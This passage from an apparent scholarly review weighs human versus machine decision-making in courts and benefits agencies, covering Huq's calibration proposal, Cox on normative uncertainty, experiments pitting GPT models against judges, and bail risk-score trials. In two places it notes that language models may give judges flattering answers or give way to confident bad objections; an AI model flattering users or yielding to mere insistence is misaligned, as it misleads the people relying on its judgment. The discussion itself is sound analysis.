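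It is harder to say whether the argument depends on vulnerability. A male obstetrician will never give birth but can treat his patients with complete respect, so a decision-maker does not have to face the same risks as the person affected. Susienka could reply that the obstetrician has known other kinds of pain and fear. A judge who could never be harmed would have to learn about pain and fear from other people, and might not understand them well enough. But vulnerable people can also misunderstand one another, as in the study in which people who had got through unemployment were less forgiving of an unemployed man. If the invulnerable judge listened to Pryce, understood what the sentence would mean for her and took responsibility for it, Pryce would have little reason to say that the judge had not respected her.

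## Is human error a reason to let machines decide?

A fallible judge has a reason to listen to Pryce but may also convict her wrongly. Some legal scholars see that risk as a reason to let machines decide. They rely on the better-decision argument, which is that the state owes people the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

Less accurate juries would convict more innocent people, and the same reasoning applies to benefits. If a new system would wrongly stop fewer payments than the officials at Pryce's agency do, a law requiring an official to decide would deprive some people of rent money they were entitled to. It is hard to tell those people that they should bear the loss so that a human could make the decision.

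Supporters of the argument can also adopt most of their opponents' values. If a critic complains that a system is biased, secretive or rude, supporters can agree that these are faults and ask engineers to fix them. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes how this turns objections of principle into technical problems. This response works less well against some intrinsic reasons for requiring a human decision-maker. Role-reversibility, for example, requires the decision-maker to live under the law it applies, and engineers cannot make a program do that.

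### Huq's search for a justification

Huq gives the most systematic version of the case. He considers state decisions that affect many people and leave enough records to make prediction possible, such as those about welfare, bail and some aspects of sentencing. He takes a right to a human decision to mean a right to human judgment after an automated system has classified someone, and he examines four possible reasons to require it at that point.

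The first is accuracy. American constitutional law requires a procedure to keep the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, but does not guarantee each person a correct result. Where humans and machines can do the same task, Huq thinks machines will often make fewer errors. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments which estimated that 20 per cent of the defendants judges released reoffended, and that a machine could halve that figure. He accepts that machines are the wrong tool for some questions, including moral ones.

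The second candidate is the affected person's interest in taking part in the decision. Huq points out that even criminal defendants usually take part through a lawyer, and that those who represent themselves must follow strict rules. He infers that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He admits in a footnote that this may not answer someone who believes the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation. As for dignity, he thinks a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's, because a powerful stranger examines the person's failings and may dislike her. He also says the hope of mercy cannot support a right.

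People also want to give reasons, as Catherine Taylor could have done when a background check flagged her by mistake. Huq takes her case seriously but warns that adding a human reviewer may increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An official who reviews them all might correct 30 of those mistakes but wrongly change 40 of the 950 correct decisions, leaving 60 errors. Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for procedures that make decisions worse in this way.

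The warning applies mainly to officials who check every decision. When reviewers see only cases where someone thinks the system is wrong, a higher proportion of those cases involve real mistakes. Huq objects that offering review after one outcome and not the other would distribute errors unevenly, but the law is often designed to do that. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, and a benefits agency might reasonably prefer overpaying someone for a month to causing an eviction.

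Huq's main evidence comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which he compares to adding human review to a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. He says racial disparities grew too, but Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi found no evidence in 2013 that the ruling had increased them. Wider differences between judges do not show that the old sentences were better. For example, the guidelines had treated one gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder, so a judge who rejected that ratio made sentencing less uniform but arguably fairer.

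The third candidate is that the state owes people reasons and individual treatment. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, for instance when police stop someone in the street, and that human decision-makers generalise too. Cox notes that Huq leaves some room for this argument where a human would have evidence about the individual and a machine would have only statistics. The fourth is the harm automation may do beyond the individual case, especially by shifting power in society. Huq finds that this does not justify a general right to a human decision either.

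But he says nobody should use a machine where no measurable outcome reflects what matters, or where the decision involves a morally charged judgment. The first limit would rule out scoring employees if no good measure of their work exists. The second should prevent a machine from deciding whether Pryce was dishonest.

### What calibration can show

Huq proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also takes account of due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If a calibrated system gives each of 200 benefit claims a 30 per cent chance of fraud, about 60 of them will be fraudulent.

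Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 10 per cent of all claims were fraudulent, a system that gave every claim a score of 10 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and completely useless. A system can also be calibrated for two groups and still burden one of them much more. In this invented example, the agency scores 100 claimants with casual jobs and 100 with steady jobs:

| | Casual jobs | Steady jobs |
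|---|---|---|
| High score (60% chance of fraud) | 30 fraudulent, 20 honest | 6 fraudulent, 4 honest |
| Low score (10% chance of fraud) | 5 fraudulent, 45 honest | 9 fraudulent, 81 honest |
| Honest claimants who get a high score | 20 of 65 (31%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but an honest person with casual work is more than six times as likely to get one. Mathematicians have shown that, outside special cases, no system can equalise all the common measures of error when the groups differ in this way. Huq sees this as a problem of equality and points out that less accurate human decisions would not solve it. He is right, but someone must still choose which measure matters most, and a right to a better decision does not settle that choice.

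Calibration also depends on a reliable record of what happened. Michigan's MiDAS system produced thousands of false findings of fraud. A new system could predict those findings perfectly and be well calibrated to a record that was mostly wrong.

The right might not help Pryce much personally. Cox cites the scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who understand Huq to be replacing individual challenges to a decision with challenges to the whole system. Pryce could then argue that the agency's second-adult flags were unreliable, if she could get the figures, but she might still be unable to make anyone consider why her brother's post comes to her home.

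### Better than whom?

In his Regulatory Review essay *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese supports Huq and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, at least for some purposes. Some claimants wait years for a human decision and then get a hurried one. He also points to eBay's automated dispute-resolution system, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

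The eBay example is weaker than it looks. People who have disputes may trade more often, which would also make them more likely to return. Users can also leave eBay for another site, whereas Pryce can get housing benefit from only one agency. But the point about waiting is good, because a right to a human decision may be worth little to someone who loses her home before the decision is made.

In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for when a machine is good enough. A program would compete with average human performers, and a panel of experts would rate the results without knowing which were the program's. Volokh would accept the program if it did at least as well as the average human. He calls this standard the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion" because it compares the machine with the person it would replace rather than with the best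 judge in the country.

It is fair to compare a machine with real judges, but Volokh's panel rates written opinions, and a program that could write a persuasive opinion for either side would do well whichever side it chose. The test would be better if the experts also checked whether the program reached the same result when someone changed an irrelevant fact.

In *Robophobia*, Woods argues that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold one another. He would judge a machine by whether it outperforms the current method, even if it has flaws. He cites studies in which patients chose a human doctor even after researchers told them the machine was more effective. He also compares Tesla's reported rate of one crash per 3.34 million miles driven with its driver-assistance technology on to an American average of one per 492,000 miles.

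The Tesla comparison shows how easily Woods's own test can go wrong. Drivers tend to use such technology on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and a human is supposed to supervise it. A fair comparison would use the same roads and similar cars. Bail decisions raise the same problem, because a court never finds out what the defendants it kept in jail would have done if released.

Preferring a human is not always a bias, since a patient may knowingly accept a slightly less accurate diagnosis from a doctor who listens to her. Woods accepts that patients might benefit from feeling respected by a human doctor, but he adds that doctors' biases can lead them to miss disease in underserved groups. He also accepts that people sometimes trust machines too much.

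### How inconsistent are judges?

Another argument for machines is based on what Cass Sunstein calls noise, or unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. If two judges sentence identical offenders to one year and nine years when both deserve five, both sentences are wrong even though their average is right. Sunstein argued in 2022 that algorithms can remove this variation because a fixed formula gives the same answer to the same facts.

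There is good evidence that human judges disagree about how to sentence the same case. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges considered the same sixteen hypothetical cases. They all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only three cases. In one case the average prison term was about a year, but one judge proposed fifteen years. Because all the judges read the same descriptions, differences between offenders cannot explain the disagreement.

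Studies of real cases are harder to interpret. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in 2007 that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same building to 88 per cent. If the court assigned cases more or less at random, differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

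The best-known study is much weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that the pattern could partly arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. The study may show some effect of tiredness, but it is poor evidence that hunger largely determines parole decisions.

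Replacing many judges with one program would reduce the differences between their sentences, but this noise is only one kind of error. A program that gave every offender in the example nine years would be consistent but wrong every time. A defendant can also appeal an unusually harsh sentence by comparing it with those other judges give, which she could not do if every court used the same program.

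Language models also lack the consistency of a fixed formula. Jonathan Choi reported in 2025 that their answers to questions of legal interpretation changed considerably with the wording of the question, the choice of model and the method of reading the output. A court could fix all three in advance, but that would only hide the noise. Pryce has little reason to be reassured that everyone got the same wording if slightly different wording would have changed her result.

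### Judges and language models on the same cases

The most direct comparisons build on earlier experiments with human judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published one in 2016, in which American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

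For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of instruction, but none made it decide more like the professional judges. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applied legal rules with little regard for anything else.

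Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, using an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some had to apply a firm rule and others a flexible standard, and the more sympathetic party also varied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

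Each of these studies uses variations on a single case, and the researchers decided which answer was correct. The judges had less time than a real appeal would allow, no clerks, and no real person waiting for the result. Running GPT-5 many times also shows how one model behaves, which is different from sampling many independent judges. Still, the judges did badly on questions judges are supposed to be good at.

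Whether the models judged better depends on why the humans departed from the law. In the war crimes case, a defendant's charm has nothing to do with whether the tribunal applied the law correctly, so the judges who responded to it probably made a mistake that the model avoided. At sentencing, however, remorse or hardship may be legally relevant, in which case a judge who ignored them would be failing to follow the law.

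The car accident is less clear. Following a firm rule lets people predict the result, and a judge who bends it for a likeable driver is unfair to the other driver. But legislators and courts adopt flexible standards because they want judges to weigh things that a rule would miss. An experimenter can design a case on which most lawyers would agree, but perfect performance on it reveals little about cases on which they would disagree.

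Settled law is sometimes wrong. For centuries English law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1991 and upheld a husband's conviction for attempted rape. A judge who strictly followed the old authorities would have acquitted him. It would be perverse to count that as better judging, although someone who thinks only Parliament should change the criminal law might defend the acquittal.

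### Do the reasons matter as well as the result?

In his 2024 article on the rule of law, Tasioulas objects that discussions of AI judges focus too much on whether their decisions comply with the law. On his view, the rule of law also requires reciprocity between judge and citizen, so a correct verdict that nobody could explain would meet only part of the ideal.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi uses a thought experiment to make a stronger claim. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict, word for word, what any human judge will write, and a "syntax monster" that predicts just as perfectly from patterns in earlier texts. Each replaces a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns of words, so neither tells him why he *ought* to pay.

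Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires judges to try to justify their decisions, but their reasons need not be correct. He contrasts judges with economists, whose market forecasts rest on causes and correlations, so nothing important would be lost if the monster replaced an economist. He argues that current kinds of AI systems are in the same position as the monster, however advanced they become.

The argument is convincing about the fraud score, which gives Pryce a pattern when she wants a justification. It is less clearly right about a language model that writes out legal arguments before it reaches a conclusion. If changing one of those arguments would change the conclusion, the arguments seem to help determine it, even though the model learned to produce them from patterns in text. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the model is still only predicting what a judge would write. But a scientist could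 describe a judge's brain entirely in terms of cells and signals without showing that the judge had no reasons. The connection between the reasons and the decision is what matters, and the war crimes experiment suggests that it can be weak in humans too.

Van Grunsven objects that automated adjudication would interfere with the moral learning that happens in courts over time. A woman who explains in court what marriage to a violent man was like may teach a judge to notice something that earlier judges missed. Other people can then learn from the judge's reasons. This worry is more plausible because the models in Posner and Saran's experiments adhered strictly to existing law, and a court that always follows precedent learns slowly.

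Her argument works best for cases that raise new questions. Few of the thousands of claims that Pryce's agency handles will change anyone's moral outlook, though nobody can be sure which ones might. Human judges also ignored marital rape for a long time, and it often took campaigners and legislators to change the law. The argument supports keeping people in courts that develop the law and letting difficult cases reach them, but it doesn't show that every decision needs a human.

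### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox criticises both sides of the debate by starting from normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when one knows the facts. A judge may know exactly why Pryce reported her wages late and still be unsure how much that should affect the result.

Defenders of human judges often say that only people can explain their decisions properly. According to Cox, they want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. She argues that a conscientious human judge will often fail to provide one.

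In her example, Turner sees a runaway driverless car heading for a van full of students. She hacks into the car and steers it away, knowing that it will hit a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues her. Judge Mann thinks two theories of what a judge should do are equally likely to be right. On one, Turner is liable because she used Primo's body as a mere means to save other people. On the other, she has a complete defence because she acted to prevent a public disaster. On either theory, the opposite ruling would be a serious and obvious wrong.

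Mann has no reason to prefer either ruling, so he may rationally toss a coin. But he should not say so in his judgment, because both theories imply that a ruling based on a coin toss would be wrong. He therefore publishes the usual legal reasons for whichever side won the toss. Those reasons may justify the ruling, but they do not fully explain why he chose it.

Cox accepts that exact ties are rare. She argues that the same gap usually appears when a judge leans towards one theory but also considers how bad a mistake would be. Her point applies even to judges who do their job well, whereas the gap in the war crimes experiment might depend on judges being lazy or biased.

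Cox has shown that human judges often don't provide aligned explanations, but she hasn't shown that their explanations have no advantage, and they may be worth more than she allows. Mann chose between two sets of reasons that he took seriously, and he could justify the coin toss too if someone asked him about it privately. His published reasons also bind him to some extent in the next case.

According to Cox, supporters of the better-decision argument assume that we know what a better decision is or, if we don't, that we should pick a standard and build it into the machine. She gives two reasons why simply picking one is irrational.

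A designer may be slightly more confident in one theory of judging than in another. If the favoured theory allows a ruling for either party but the other allows only a ruling for the claimant, the designer should make the machine rule for the claimant, because that ruling is acceptable on both theories. A machine that follows only the favoured theory might rule against her, needlessly risking a wrong decision.

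The stakes can matter even when the theories conflict. Suppose the designer is 90 per cent confident in a theory that treats ruling for the claimant as a trivial mistake, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a rival theory that treats ruling against the claimant as a terrible one. If a trivial mistake counts as 1 and a terrible one as 100, ruling for the claimant has an expected loss of 0.9 and ruling against the claimant has an expected loss of 10. A machine that follows the more likely theory would rule against the claimant and so take the much larger risk. The comparison is harder than this example suggests because, as Cox points out, rival theories may have no common scale for measuring mistakes.

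Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges where explanations matter most. She also concludes that the better-decision argument fails because it ignores uncertainty about what is better or resolves it wrongly. She does not conclude that people have a right to a human decision or that humans judge better. Instead of asking whether humans or machines are better, she would ask about the "scope of choice", meaning how much we should settle at once when we are unsure what is right.

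An ordinary machine settles many cases in advance. Cox thinks that is probably appropriate for driverless cars, since nobody has time to deliberate during a crash. Courts may need to settle a narrower range of cases in advance, because part of their purpose is to confront hard cases. But she offers no general method for choosing the range, and she warns that different choices can lead to conflicting results.

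Cox also leaves room for other kinds of machine. Some computer scientists are designing systems that are uncertain about their own objectives, act cautiously and ask people questions. Cox says these systems might be suitable even for adjudication if they can work with a narrow scope of choice, though they do this only in conversation with humans. She also suggests that judges could use language models to find conflicts among their own principles, but warns that the models may give flattering answers or weaken the judges' skills.

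### Would a machine that doubted itself be as good?

The case for shared fallibility rests partly on the claim that awareness of possible error improves judgment, and Cox's example of the terrible mistake supports it well. A judge who is 90 per cent sure that Pryce should lose may have good reason to rule for her if the remaining 10 per cent includes the possibility of a grave injustice. A judge who never doubted her own view would not see that reason.

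However, people who make mistakes do not necessarily realise that they do. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported on a survey that asked American federal magistrate judges how often higher courts overturned their decisions compared with those of their colleagues. About 56 per cent placed themselves in the quarter with the fewest reversals. An official can likewise make mistakes every week and never think of telephoning a claimant.

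A machine could be designed to take account of the uncertainty in its predictions. If it estimated a 60 per cent chance that Pryce's claim was fraudulent, it could leave her payment running, tell her about the second adult in its records and ask for an explanation, as a careful official would. If awareness of error is valuable because it prevents payments from being wrongly stopped, a cautious machine is valuable for the same reason. The agency could also check whether the machine's estimated uncertainty matched its error rate, which few agencies do for their staff.

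The system's uncertainty estimates might still miss important sources of error. A system can assign high confidence to predictions about a kind of household that hardly appears in its data, and it may not account for the possibility that someone sleeps somewhere other than their address in a database. Confidence in moral judgments is even harder to check. The agency can eventually find out where the brother lives and compare the answer with the system's prediction, but no record shows how much mercy Pryce deserved. If a machine gave a 70 per cent probability that her sentence was just, nobody would know how to check whether the figure was calibrated.

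A machine might disclose more of its uncertainty than a judge would. Cox's Judge Mann has good reason to keep his uncertainty out of his judgment, so the losing party may think the case was easy and decide not to appeal. A court could require a machine to record its uncertainty separately and show it to both parties, so that Pryce would know whether an appeal was worth her time.

Whether a decision can be appealed depends mostly on the legal system, not on the character of whoever made it. Higher courts overturn arrogant judges as well as humble ones, and they could overturn a machine. A good judge is also willing to change her mind during the hearing. Language models can revise their answers when someone gives them a new fact, but they may also give way to someone who merely insists, which in a judge would be weakness rather than humility. A useful test would present the same machine with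 good objections and with confident bad ones, and check whether it can tell them apart.

A machine that passed that test would have the practical benefits of humility, which an overconfident human judge would lack. Pryce might still want a judge who is troubled by the thought of having wronged her. That wish has more to do with Susienka's idea of bearing the moral weight of a decision than with making fewer mistakes.

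## Do human reviewers correct machine errors and make decisions seem fairer?

A human reviewer improves a machine's decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. The best field studies come from American bail courts, and their results differ. In one Wisconsin county, the court probably did better than a risk score alone would have. In an American city elsewhere, most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. Experiments on public opinion suggest that people find a machine's decision fairer if a human has reviewed it, even if the review was cursory.

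### When review reduces errors

Suppose every decision is either right or wrong, such as whether to stop a benefit or keep paying it. The system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of the wrong decisions, which corrects them, and a share *f* of the right ones, which spoils them. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part represents the machine's mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the second represents the mistakes she adds. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

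A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of wrong decisions and overturns only 3 per cent of right ones sounds useful, but her value depends on the system she reviews. In an invented example with 1,000 decisions:

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 50 | 200 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 20 | 80 |
| Right decisions she spoils | 28.5 | 24 |
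| Mistakes after review | 58.5 (5.85%) | 144 (14.4%) |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system is wrong in about 7 per cent of cases. If an agency improves its software so that the error rate falls below that level, she will introduce more errors than she corrects, even if she works as well as before.

A reviewer who overrides at random reverses right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Some systems are wrong that often. In the EU's automated checks on airline passengers, for example, at least five out of six matches proved false. A reviewer of those matches reduces errors unless she is more than five times as likely to clear a true match as a false one.

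*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on reviewers' competence. Suppose the better system in the table sends only its 100 least certain decisions to the reviewer, and 25 of them are wrong. She corrects ten and changes about two correct decisions to wrong ones, so the total falls from 50 mistakes to about 42. But she never sees the other 25 mistakes, which the system made with high confidence. Pryce's case might be one of them, because a database entry that lists a second adult at her address looks like solid evidence.

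The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes are often worse than others. With the better system, the reviewer in the table removes 20 mistakes and adds 28.5. If she removes wrongful stops and adds overpayments, the agency should still keep her provided a wrongful stop is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an overpayment. A reviewer who fears criticism for missing fraud might instead remove overpayments and add wrongful stops, and then the agency would be better off without her even if total mistakes fell slightly.

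### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers often rely on the same information as the system. An official who checks Pryce's claim against the address database will find the second adult there, just as the software did. Suppose half of a system's mistakes come from bad records that the reviewer also trusts. If she catches none of those and 80 per cent of the rest, she catches 40 per cent overall. With perfect attention, she would still catch only 50 per cent. A telephone call to the claimant, however, could reveal that the record is wrong. Also, if engineers fix the mistakes that people easily spot, the rest will be harder for reviewers to catch.

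Automation bias is a different problem: the reviewer has the information she needs but still defers to the system. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of the events that mattered, while those with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, although their instruments showed them.

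People can also trust a system too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes earlier experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even though it still outperformed the human alternative. An official who distrusts a good system can increase the error rate by overriding correct decisions, whereas one who approves everything leaves it unchanged.

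Working conditions may encourage deference too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public register of algorithms stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from the tool's recommendation. The risk is plausible, but nobody measured how often these pressures change a decision.

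Studies of public officials are less discouraging than the flight experiment. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, although people could still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

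A fault in a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether human reviewers correct machine errors. The tool scores calls to a hotline about possible abuse or neglect, and for a time it displayed some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

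### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at first court hearings, where the court decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to go free (cash bail) or can leave after signing a promise to return (a signature bond). The PSA uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

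In the trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes also heard from the defence about the person's job and family, which the PSA does not consider.

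Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 early cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen it, and 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so a regulator who knew only the second figure could not infer that the court usually deferred to the recommendation.

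Judging which decisions were right is harder, because nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The case number determined who received the score, so the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. That unknown share cancels out when the researchers compare the groups' error rates. The score never decided cases alone, but where it agreed with the judge, the result would have been the same if it had. The researchers therefore needed to calculate best and worst cases only for the disagreements.

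Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate or reliably improve the judge's choices about when to depart from the recommendation. But decisions based on the score alone would probably have been worse than the judge's, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024 that is much less capable than current ones.

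The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the risk was missing court, the data clearly favoured the judge over the score only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. When the risk was violent crime, the data clearly favoured the judge even if an unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

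Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), who ran the trial, published its final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They report that the recommendations moved decisions modestly in the expected direction. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the court had the score and 58 per cent when it did not. But across all cases in the trial, 28 per cent of people committed a new crime before their cases ended when the court had the score and 27 per cent when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures to appear, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

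Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the crime rate did not change. The PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to deter very few people. They estimate that the court's bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If that is right, the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence of how well the court used the score, since even perfect bail decisions could not have changed the rate much.

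### Judges who override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look less accurate simply for preferring to release more people. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

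They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm, so human review can improve decisions, depending on who does it.

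The conflict with the Dane County findings may be smaller than it looks, because the two places used different tools and the studies addressed different questions. In the Dane County cases where the judge had not seen the score, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36.5 per cent of people and the judge imposed it on 25.2 per cent. Part of the judge's advantage may have been leniency, which the county could have built into the software by changing the formula. Leniency could not have given the judges in the other city an advantage, because Angelova and colleagues compared them with the algorithm at the same release rate.

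The judges who beat the algorithm had similar politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing the case of a defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

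Better information therefore helps only reviewers who interpret it correctly. Pryce's official needs to find out where the brother sleeps, but she should not treat casual work as a sign of dishonesty. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight rule suits every reviewer. An agency could let its most accurate reviewers override the system and give the others less freedom to do so, but it would first have to measure each reviewer's accuracy.

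Pressure on judges does not seem to make up for a lack of skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) later found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their usual decisions, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. An agency that watches its staff closely might likewise make them more cautious but no more accurate.

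### Who benefits from overrides

A reviewer can treat some people worse without changing the total number of mistakes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that recommendations can change the consequences of a decision for the judge, apart from the information they contain. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

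Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This could happen even if no judge treated the two groups differently, so an audit of individual judges might find nothing wrong. For instance, judges with mostly white defendants might be more likely to follow lenient recommendations.

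Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia's criminal courts changed their sentencing after the state introduced a risk score, but without any detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of this research, *Man and Machine*, notes that judges' departures from the recommendations varied with offenders' age, marital status, employment and race, and led to longer sentences for Black offenders.

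Stevenson and Doleac think some of the judges may have had aims other than preventing reoffending. A judge who spares a nineteen-year-old prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think prison would be too harsh. Under the model, such an override counts as a mistake if he reoffends, although the sentence may have been just. The bail studies are therefore better evidence of reviewers' accuracy than sentencing studies, especially where the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

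Researchers can test how much a score influences people's decisions even when there is no agreed way to tell whether the human or the algorithm is right. The college admissions study proposes testing whether a different score would change the decision about the same applicant. The same test at sentencing would show whether judges depend on the score.

Overrides can also narrow a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that if the Allegheny tool had decided alone, it would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. Call screeners reduced the difference to 9 points. A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were better, because the right number of investigations depends on which children were in danger.

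### Green's warning and later evidence

In his 2022 survey of oversight policies, Green argued that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to use faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the officials who operate the algorithms. An official who approves three hundred stops a day might take the blame for Pryce's missing rent, although a manager set the quota and a contractor built the system.

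Green proposed that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, and publish evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. He did not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Dane County did part of what he proposed by testing its score on half its cases, although it ran the test in real hearings.

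Later evidence supports Green's first claim only in part. Some of the strongest support comes from Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges mostly did worse than the score when they overrode it. But these judges erred by overriding the score badly, whereas critics of oversight usually fear blind approval. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence in the available research that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the recommendations even lost influence over time.

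Researchers have mostly found small effects. In a 2019 laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Yiling Chen, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm. An analysis that combined 22 studies of real risk tools found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

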